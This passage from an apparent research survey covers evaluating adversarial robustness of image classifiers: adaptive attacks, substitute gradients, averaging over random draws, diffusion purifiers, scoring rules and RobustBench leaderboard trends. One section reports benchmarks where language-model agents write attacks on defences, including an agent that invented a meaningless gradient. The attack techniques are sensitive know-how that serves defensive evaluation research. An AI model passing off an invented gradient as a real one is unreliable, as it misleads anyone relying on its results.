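If the image at some α is stable but too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the original. If the image is too close to the boundary to be stable, the search moves back towards x′. Halving the interval each time often finds a point that passes both checks. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced values of α was slower and could miss such a point, because the right α was sometimes below 0.0001.

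### When a higher loss means a worse attack

Gradient masking prevents an attack from finding a high loss. But if the loss is a poor measure of success, even a perfect search may return an image that fails to fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack.

Their clearest example is a defence that uses asymmetrical adversarial training. Each class has a detector trained to score ordinary images of that class high and altered images of other classes low. In one version, the model picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The defence's inventors attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes.

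Suppose there are three classes, class 1 is correct, and the model rejects any image whose highest score is below 3.

| Image | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Inventors' loss | Class 2's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | class 1 |
| change A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | −2 | class 1 |
| change B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | class 2 |

The inventors' loss is higher for change A, which raises every score by 4 and leaves the answer unchanged, than for change B, which fools the model. An attacker who maximised this loss perfectly might still choose an image that doesn't fool the model.

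Tramèr's team replaced it with a targeted loss. For a target class t with detector scores hᵢ, the attack first raises

h_t − max_{i≠t} hᵢ,

which is the target's lead over the best other class. In the example, change A gains nothing and change B gains four points. Once the target is slightly ahead, the attack raises only h_t, to get the image past the rejection threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, this lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

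Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and its detectors produced recognisable pictures when run in reverse. Tramèr and colleagues therefore thought a much lower accuracy was unlikely, though they had no certificate to prove it. The defence seems to provide some robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training.

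Even an inconsistent loss can work. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that use different numerical precision, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr's team averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average, knowing that this might waste effort on the third network. A hundred steps of PGD still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. The team had planned to design a better loss only if the simple one failed.

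### K-winners-take-all under stronger attacks

The k-winners-take-all defence was built to make gradients useless. It replaces the ordinary ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and a layer produces 3.00, 2.99, 1.20 and 0.40, only the first value is kept. If a tiny change to the image then raises the second value to 3.01, the first becomes zero and the second is kept instead, so the next layer receives a very different signal.

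With many such layers, the loss resembles a series of small flat steps. Tramèr and colleagues found that it jumped even when they changed the input by less than 0.1%. The gradient describes the step the image is on but not how the loss changes at the step's edge. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

The defence's inventors had used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and had not repeated them. They also tested the defence on images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest kind of black-box attack. According to Tramèr's team, such images usually fool the defended network less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robustness below about 50%.

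The table lists the scores from successive evaluations at 8/255. The first four rows are for the network with 79.28% clean accuracy that Croce and Hein tested.

| Network | Test | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's | published claim | 52.4 |
| Croce and Hein's | AutoAttack | 18.50 |
| Croce and Hein's | Square Attack, ten restarts, 500 images | 8.0 |
| Croce and Hein's | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack | 7.40 |
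| ResNet-18, adversarial training | published claim | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | attack by Tramèr's team | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | published claim | 13.1 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | attack by Tramèr's team | 0 |

The two teams seem to have tested different networks, since the claimed figures differ (52.4% and 50.0%). This may explain part of the difference between 7.40% and 0.16%, but both attacks show that the claims were far too high.

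At each step, Tramèr's team estimated the overall slope of the loss around the image from 20,000 randomly altered copies, with noise about as large as the whole perturbation budget. To see why sampling this widely helps, suppose the loss depends on one colour value and is 1 below 100 and 4 above it. The gradient at 99 is zero, but the average slope between 95 and 103 is (4 − 1)/8, or 0.375, so the attacker can see that raising the value increases the loss.

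The paper is unclear about how this average was computed. Its formula averages the model's gradients at the altered copies, but the text describes a black-box attack that compares loss values. The black-box attack fits the explanation better, because averaging gradients that are all zero would still give zero.

The attack also took far more computation than AutoAttack. With 100 steps and 20,000 copies per step, it evaluated the network two million times per image, 400 times as many as AutoAttack's single run of Square Attack. Running it on every model would hardly be practical for a benchmark that tests dozens, and would add little for models whose gradients can already guide an attack.

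The 0.16% result also shows that the defence undermined adversarial training, since a ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy at the same budget. Adding k-winners-take-all probably made the attack used in training fail too, so the network learned only from weak examples. Thermometer encoding had the same effect to a lesser degree.

### Choosing among existing attacks automatically

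Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because none of their strategies would have worked on all 13 defences. This is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but it does not rule out a program that chooses or writes a different attack for each defence.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes open-source software that chooses from more than 50 attacks. It first runs two quick checks. One tests for masked gradients, and the other estimates robustness without running an attack, based on how well the network separates the classes internally. The software then moves from attacks that need less computation to stronger ones, using a record of earlier results to select the next attack.

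Talluri tested it on models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and reports that 92% of the cases flagged for masked gradients had them. This does not show how many models with masked gradients went unflagged, which matters more if the software is to replace a human evaluator. The quick robustness estimate ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means that at least 90% of pairs of models were in the same order if there were no ties. But the estimate may make the same mistakes as AutoAttack on defences that need an adaptive attack.

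Choosing well among known attacks would have solved some of the problems that Tramèr's team found. Breaking ADP took more steps and a different kind of search, and software could try both without any analysis of the defence. The asymmetrical detectors were harder to break because someone had to notice that the loss rewarded the wrong images and write a new one. Talluri's list of features includes selecting attacks but not designing new losses.

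Fixed attacks are also improving. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, which did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. It deals with losses where one term's gradient is much larger than the rest and leads the search in a poor direction.

### Language models as attackers

A language model that can read and write code could in principle do the whole job. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 75 implementations of image defences. They started with 612,495 research papers and used two automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe defences. From these they chose 211 that differed from one another and had public code. Most of the code still would not run after several hours of work, often because it needed outdated software. That left 46 papers, with 51 implementations. The other 24 implementations came from a course that teaches students to break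 defences, which the course's designers had rewritten to be easy to analyse.

The attacking model gets the defence's code, a working function that classifies images, 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It must return an altered version of every image, and there is no limit on computation. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half its clean accuracy.

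When asked to write an attack in one go, the models broke nothing, even with eight attempts. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that can run programs, read the results and revise its work. It has four tasks:

1. Write a version of the defence that takes an image and returns class probabilities.
2. Make that version differentiable.
3. Run FGSM, the one-step attack, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
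4. Extend it to PGD.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first task for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. Most of the failures came before any attack began. Some defences process images in ways that are hard to rewrite in the required form, and others contain steps with no obvious differentiable replacement. For one of these, the agent invented a gradient that was just the sum of the pixel values.

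The main skill in Tramèr et al.'s evaluations was recognising and correcting a misleading gradient, and the agent did not do this even when it could follow the gradient. The first AutoAdvExBench results therefore partly support their view. The agent could often run a standard attack on unfamiliar code, but it seldom worked out why the attack had failed.

Old software was another obstacle. The models broke none of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. This limits automation, but we can infer little from it about whether a model understands adversarial examples.

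The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), adds a newer model and the combined results of a group of agents. The table gives the percentage of defences broken.

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| combined agents | 87 | 37 |

The first version of the paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on research code as 13% in the abstract and 17% beside a graph. With either figure, the model did much better on the exercises. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of real research code, and the exercises do contain simplified versions of published defences. Success on the exercises was also a poor predictor of success on research code, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer exercises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but more research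 defences.

Code is probably only part of the explanation, because the research set also includes defences that nobody should expect to break. On average, the defended CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected keep more than half their clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so a typical one would count as unbroken. The highest possible score on the research code is therefore below 100%, and an agent that fails to break a defence may still have attacked it well.

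### Defences the agents did not break

The detailed results in the first version help to show whether a defence survived because it was strong or because the attack was weak. Four defences based on adversarial training, including TRADES, kept between 57% and 62% accuracy under the best agent. The agents had found many adversarial examples for these networks. Their failure to break the defences is not surprising, since even strong attacks leave similar networks with more than half their clean accuracy.

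Other defences barely lost any accuracy, which is more suspicious. The best agent lowered a Stable Neural ODE's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.9%. On RobustBench, the best known accuracy for a defence of this kind is 64.20%, although the network may not be the same. Ensemble Everything Everywhere fell only from 85.2% to 83.7%.

Six of the defences that Tramèr's team broke also appear in AutoAdvExBench. The agents did not break two of them, EMPIR and Turning a Weakness into a Strength. For the other four, the table compares the percentage accuracy remaining after each attack, at nearly the same budget.

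| Defence | Tramèr's team | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| Mixup inference | 43.9 | 1.9 |
| Error-correcting codes | below 5 | 62.9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | below 0.5 | no result from any agent |

The human team and the agents attacked different networks, so small differences between their results mean little. Tramèr's team attacked Mixup inference on an adversarially trained network that kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without the defence, so their attack, which left 43.9%, removed nearly all of the defence's benefit. The agents' much lower figure probably reflects a weaker underlying network. But the last two rows show a clear gap between the human team and the agents. In both cases the team found a problem in how the defence computed its scores and bypassed it, and no agent did.

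The k-winners-take-all result is the best evidence that the work can be automated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the network's accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%, and its attacks cost about 50 cents per defence on average. The other agents that produced an attack left accuracy between 8.1% and 58.4%, so success depended heavily on which model was used. It is also uncertain how much understanding the agent's success reflects. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free search alone can break many of the defences in their benchmark, and that the models' training data may have included published attacks on some of them. They doubt that the training data affected the results much, because giving a model the paper that broke a defence hardly improved its success rate.

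Breaking an implementation also doesn't always refute the original defence. To run so many defences, the researchers sometimes used simplified versions or possibly suboptimal settings. They therefore present the scores as a test of language models and warn against using them to judge individual defences.

Building adaptive attacks now looks at least partly automatable, but the agents tested so far cannot replace an expert evaluator. The newest model named in these results, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, and more recent models may do considerably better. *Claudini* (2026), which studies attacks on language models, argues that new defences should at minimum be tested against automated attack research by AI agents.

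## How are randomised, purifying and self-adjusting defences evaluated?

Many defences that need an adaptive attack randomise their answers, contain a step with no useful gradient, or run an optimisation for every image. RobustBench excludes such defences from its leaderboards, so researchers must test them in other ways. There are techniques for attacking each kind, but the results also depend on how the evaluator counts errors, because a randomised model can be right on one run and wrong on the next.

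### Robust accuracy when answers are random

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, compare several ways of scoring a randomised model. Suppose the evaluator runs the model N times on each of S altered images. Each run is called a draw. Let A(j, i) be 1 if the model misclassifies image j on draw i, and 0 otherwise. The average robust accuracy is

1 − (1/NS) Σⱼ Σᵢ A(j, i),

and the worst-case robust accuracy, which counts an image as broken if any draw goes wrong, is

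1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ A(j, i).

The model can also take a majority vote, classifying each image N times and returning the most common answer. Many earlier papers used a single draw, which has the same expected value as the average but is noisier.

These measures can rank two models differently. For example, model A might have a 20% chance of misclassifying each altered image, while model B always misclassifies the same 20 of 100 images and classifies the rest correctly.

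| Model | One draw, on average | Worst of 11 draws | Majority of 11 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 9% | 99% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly will soon defeat model A, but a majority vote removes almost all its errors. The worst-case score depends heavily on the number of tries. If an image has a 1% chance of fooling the model on each try, the model classifies it correctly every time in ten tries with a probability of about 90%, but in 128 tries with a probability of only 28%.

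In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also argue that a single draw understates the risk from repeated submissions. They typically allow ten draws, reasoning that a login system would block the attacker after that. Kassis's team replies that spam filters and similar systems may allow unlimited tries. The right number of draws therefore depends on how people use the model, and should be part of the threat model.

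Kassis and colleagues prefer majority voting and criticise the average because a few fragile images could dominate it. That objection is overstated, since one image in a test of 256 can lower the average by at most 0.4 points. A better objection is that the average cannot distinguish model A from model B. Majority voting also has a drawback, which is that the model must process every image N times.

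### Averaging gradients over many draws

An attacker does not know which random numbers a defence will use next. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used against stochastic activation pruning, therefore estimates the average gradient from n draws:

gₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(x, rᵢ), y),

where rᵢ stands for the random numbers in draw i. If one draw's gradient has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws.

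Suppose the true average gradient for one colour value is 0.1, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so its success depends on how often that sign is right.

| Draws averaged | Standard deviation | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67% |
| 128 | 0.09 | 87% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 92% |

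An attack can also make up for noisy gradients by taking more steps. Two teams attacked Adaptive Denoising Purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, used ten steps with 200 draws per step and reduced the defence's accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used 200 steps with 20 draws per step and reduced it to 33.48%.

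### Substitute gradients and compression defences

Averaging doesn't help if every draw has a zero gradient. Suppose a defence applies a cleaning step g before the classifier f. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

J_g(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x),

where J_g(x) describes how each output value of g changes with each input value. If g rounds colours, J_g(x) is zero almost everywhere. BPDA, the technique that Athalye and colleagues used on thermometer encoding, runs the real g forward to obtain u but replaces J_g on the backward pass with the derivative of a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which assumes that g leaves the image unchanged.

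For example, suppose g rounds to the nearest multiple of ten and turns a value of 97 into 100. If the classifier's gradient at 100 indicates that a higher value would help the attack, the attacker raises 97. Once the value passes 105, g outputs 110 and the classifier's input changes. Treating g as the identity would mislead the attacker if g inverted the colours instead, because raising the input would then lower the output.

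Many practical defences change the image too much for the identity to be a good substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring filters and JPEG compression stay close to the identity, so BPDA works fairly well against them. Diffusion-based purifiers make larger changes, even to unaltered images, and BPDA is much less effective against them. Croce and colleagues add that the identity can be a poor substitute for any procedure with many iterations.

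Compression defences show why an evaluator should try several gradients. These defences compress an image and rebuild it before classification, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) attacked several of them on ImageNet with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. It computed gradients through the defence itself (using a smooth version of JPEG), by treating the defence as the identity function, and through a neural network trained to imitate the defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50 classifier.

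| Compression model | No attack | Defence's gradient | Identity | Trained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior looks perfectly robust when the attack uses Hyperprior's own gradient, but has almost no robustness against the trained substitute. In a separate test with 400 steps, replacing its gradient with random noise made almost no difference (79.22% accuracy instead of 78.92%). For HiFiC and CRDR, the defence's own gradient was the most effective of the three. Testing with only one kind of gradient would therefore have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one of these defences.

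HiFiC and the high-realism version of CRDR produce images that resemble natural photographs by adding plausible detail to replace what compression removed. Räber and colleagues conclude that this realism makes a defence harder to attack and that gradient masking does not explain the effect. But high-realism CRDR's accuracy falls when the attack runs for more steps. On a sample of 5,000 images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 36.10% after ten steps and 19.22% after 400. At 8/255, it was 6.46% after 400 steps.

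Realism did help in the longer test. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while the low-realism version kept about 17% (an accuracy of 7.68%). The evidence against masking is weaker. The loss around images varied about equally in both versions, so realism doesn't seem to add masking. But it varied roughly six times as much as it did for the classifier alone, so a better attack might lower both scores.

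### The cost of differentiating through a diffusion model

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with a neural network trained on natural images. The noisy image is

x* = √α · x + √(1 − α) · r,

where r is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and α sets how much of the original remains. Suppose α is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1. The added noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, which is 0.063 on this scale. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. Too little of it leaves them in place, while too much destroys the picture's content. *DiffAttack* (2023) accordingly found that a moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy.

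Every step is differentiable, so in principle an attacker can compute the exact gradient. In practice, ordinary differentiation stores the network's intermediate results for every step. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes of memory, and some purifiers use many more. Attackers have tried three ways around this:

- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving another equation backwards, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
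- A surrogate process removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary differentiation fits in memory. Its gradient is approximate.
- Checkpointing stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. It gives the exact gradient but takes more time.

The choice of gradients greatly affects measured robustness. Lee and Kim used PGD with EOT to attack DiffPure, an influential diffusion purifier from 2022. Its robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The next table shows the accuracy (%) of four defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under BPDA and under the strongest attack Lee and Kim ran using direct or surrogate gradients. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that uses the original image to guide the cleaning, and DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

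| Defence | BPDA | Direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | 0.00 |

Testing GDMP with BPDA also failed to reveal that one kind of guidance made the defence less robust. Under BPDA, accuracy was 75.23% without guidance and 74.02% with it. When the attack used surrogate gradients instead, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 6.88% with it.

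AutoAttack overestimated DiffPure's robustness, leaving it with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure was well behind adversarially trained networks of the same size, which kept about 65% or 66% under PGD. When Lee and Kim placed a purifier in front of one such network, its accuracy fell from 69.03% to 58.24%. Räber and colleagues similarly found that high-realism compression lowered the accuracy of all 11 RobustBench models they tested.

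Despite these results, some newer papers still use the identity substitute. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) includes a test with BPDA and EOT and explains that exact gradients take too much time and memory.

### What DiffBreak corrected

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the backward pass repeats the forward pass faithfully. Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, a common software library rounded the time values, so the network received slightly different values on the two passes. Others did not reuse the random noise, which matters for guided purifiers. None included the gradient that flows through the guidance. Many attacks also averaged too few draws because their code processed the draws one at a time.

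After correcting these faults, Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure and GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. They used AutoAttack with ten draws to compute each gradient and ten to score each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a WideResNet-70-16 classifier.

| Defence | Gradient | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | corrected | 17.19 | 39.45 |
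| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | corrected | 7.03 | 16.80 |

Better gradients explain only part of the drop to 17.19%. With a single draw, Kassis and colleagues' corrected attack left DiffPure with 48.05%, close to the 46.84% and 51.13% that Lee and Kim had found for two sizes of classifier. This single-draw attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might have done better, but much of the further drop to 17.19% probably comes from giving the attacker ten tries.

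The corrections also cast doubt on attacks designed for diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues argued that averaging over all draws can mislead an attack, and built DiffHammer to concentrate on the draws most likely to fail. When Kassis's team reran it with corrected gradients, it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy under majority voting to 38.28%, only three images fewer than the ordinary attack left. On GDMP it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% instead of 16.80%.

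Kassis and colleagues argue that the ordinary attack succeeds because it manipulates the purifier as well as the classifier. An attacker with the right gradient can steer the denoising steps towards an image of another class. Their formal argument treats the purifier's fixed weights as varying with the input, so the experiments are more convincing evidence.

The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Without the gradient through that guidance, an attacker has almost no information about how to change the input. MimicDiffusion's published robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10 was 92.67%. After restoring the missing gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% for a majority vote over 128 draws and 2.73% for the worst of 128 draws.

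*DiffBreak* also reports accuracies near zero under majority voting, but under a different threat model. The attack makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, limited by a perceptual similarity score instead of an ℓ∞ budget. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.13%. Even with an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier, accuracy was only 0.78%. *TARO* (2026) proposes a purifier that did substantially better against this attack in the paper's own tests, where a version of DiffPure scored 0.0%.

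Other research questions whether these purifiers actually clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths or redirects the attacker's changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that the purifiers' robustness comes mainly from randomness that hides effective attack directions. This would explain why the scores depend so much on the number of draws.

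### Defences that optimise while classifying

Most defences that adjust the image or the network during classification build on an existing network, so the obvious comparison is with that network alone. Croce and colleagues retested nine such defences and found that the original papers had overstated the robustness of all nine. The table shows seven of the defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracy in per cent. The second column gives classification time relative to the network alone.

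| Defence | Time | Claimed | Retested | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Raising the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
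| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The first four defences did worse than the network alone. An altered image that fails to fool the network may still end up close to the boundary between two classes, where the defence's own adjustment can push it across. The loss is clearest for AID-purifier, at 5.5 points. For the first two defences, it is only about 17 and 20 images out of 1,000. However, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* supports the result for Stable Neural ODE. AutoAttack with exact gradients reduced the defence's accuracy to 49.28%, compared with 53.69% for the network alone.

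One mistake affected several of the original tests. Researchers attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack and then ran the complete defence on the resulting images. But by default AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot fool the network, so on a robust network most of the transferred images were unchanged. This made Stable Neural ODE appear to have 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues also transferred high-loss images that had not fooled the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

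The anti-adversary defence changes each image to make the network more confident in its current answer. Apart from rounding errors, this cannot change which class the network chooses, so it cannot change the true robust accuracy. It only makes the network's scores less useful to an attacker. An attack that used only the chosen class and made 10,000 queries left robust accuracy at 66.6% both with and without the defence.

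*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that alters the scores returned to users, without changing the top class, to increase the number of queries a black-box attacker needs. The fair test of such a defence is the attacker's success rate at a stated query limit, because the defence leaves robust accuracy over all allowed input changes the same.

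A modest adaptation of BPDA was enough to break other test-time defences. One defence corrects a network's internal activations for each image, and its inventors had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Croce and colleagues attacked it by treating the corrections as fixed when computing the gradient. At a budget of 2/255, this reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and replacing PGD with Auto-PGD reduced it further to 5.6%. Against self-supervised purification, they averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image, which reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

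### Requirements for a standard test

A leaderboard for these defences would have to fix the scoring rule and the number of draws. Publishing how often the model misclassifies each altered image would be more informative. If that rate is q, the model classifies the image correctly in all of N independent tries with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, so readers could work out the risk for their own application. A defence that uses majority voting would need a separate entry because it is a different model and requires more computation.

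The test would also need to verify its gradients. Lee and Kim recommend differentiating directly through the whole defence where memory allows, and using a surrogate process otherwise. After finding earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, *ADBM* (2024) recommends checkpointing with many steps and draws. Given the faults that Kassis and colleagues found, a sensible check would compare checkpointed gradients with ordinary ones on a shortened purifier that fits in memory.

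No single attack would be enough, since the most effective one differed across the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested. They recommend combining direct attacks, several BPDA substitutes, black-box attacks and images transferred from the underlying network, including images that failed to fool it. For randomised defences, they suggest using EOT or fixing the random numbers. Fixing them can show how much the randomness contributes, and it lowered the accuracy of the defence based on natural supervision from 58.4% to 56.4%. The leaderboard should also list the underlying network's robust accuracy, so that a useless addition to a strong network does not look effective.

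The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Lee and Kim's attack computed 4,000 gradients per image, each through several denoising steps, and they tested 512 images. Kassis and colleagues used 256, which gives their 39.45% for DiffPure a margin of error of about six points either way. That is precise enough to refute a claim of 80% but not to rank defences a few points apart. Larger samples would be slow to process even without an attack. According to Räber and colleagues, Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour to process 100 ImageNet images on one graphics card, so classifying 5,000 images once would take more than two days.

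## What do leaderboard ranks show, and what do they leave out?

Purifying defences are so slow to test that researchers use small samples of images, which often leave the ranking of these defences uncertain. RobustBench has less of this problem because it accepts only deterministic networks and attacks all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. But a rank still depends on which attacks people have tried, which images are in the test set and which changes the attacker may make.

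### The current leaders

In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard was a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a 2024 paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. The MeanSparse model that Bunzel names as the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, is this network with an added operation.

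The operation reduces small variations in the network's internal features around their mean to remove the attacker's changes, but this can also flatten the gradient. Under AutoAttack, the operation appeared to add 1.57 points to Bartoldson's network and 1.01 points to another CIFAR-10 network. After the later attacks with BPDA, their best known scores were 0.61 and 2.13 points lower with the operation than without it.

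MeanSparse leads all four leaderboards that Bunzel studied when models are ranked by AutoAttack score. When they are ranked by best known accuracy, it is second on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞. A WideResNet-70-16 from the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* is first on CIFAR-100, with 42.66%.

Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024, but newer papers claim higher scores. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% for their largest transformer, a score that would rank first on CIFAR-10 if RobustBench listed the model and no stronger attack lowered the score. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims 76.4% on a shortened test.

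### Where the gains came from

In an old copy of RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 entry from October 2020 had 65.87% robust accuracy. The record has since risen by 7.84 points. The rise would be 9.41 points using MeanSparse's AutoAttack score, but about a sixth of that disappears under a stronger attack. The table lists the successive records by best known accuracy.

| Year | Robust accuracy, % | Network | Added training images |
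|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65.87 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| 2021 | 66.56 | WideResNet-70-16 | real |
| 2023 | 70.69 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | 71.07 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

More than half the rise came in one step, from 66.56% to 70.69%, with no change in network design. The number of synthetic images alone does not explain this step. A 2021 entry used the same design with 100 million synthetic images and reached 66.10%, 4.59 points less than the 2023 entry reached with half as many. The title of the 2023 paper credits better diffusion models, the programs that generated the images. That is plausible, but the leaderboard does not record how long each team trained or with what settings, so it cannot show whether the gain came from better images or better training.

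Some pairs of entries differ in fewer respects and give a rough idea of what each factor contributes.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added images | 44.04 → 58.04 | 14.00 |
| real images added | WideResNet-70-16, one 2020 paper | 57.14 → 65.87 | 8.73 |
| network about seven times larger | one million synthetic images, one 2021 paper | 60.73 → 64.20 | 3.47 |
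| training loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31 → 67.73 | 0.42 |
| details of the network design | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69 → 71.07 | 0.38 |

These gains can't be added up, because each depends on the improvements the network already had. The first row covers several years of improvements to a weak starting point, while the last two rows compare models that were already near the top. Even pairs from the same paper may differ in settings that the leaderboard doesn't list.

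The gain from size is fairly consistent. In three other papers that tested both a WideResNet-28-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 with the same kind and amount of added data, the larger network scored 2.31 to 3.11 points higher. The first number in each name is the network's depth, and the second is the factor that multiplies its width. The number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, which explains the sevenfold difference in weights.

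The same rule applies to the 2024 record. Bartoldson and colleagues also entered a WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many weights as the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 but scored 71.59%, 0.90 points more. Size therefore cannot explain that lead, which probably came from the 300 million synthetic images and the way the team trained the network. The WideResNet-94-16, which has about 4.6 times as many weights as the WideResNet-82-8, scored another 2.12 points higher.

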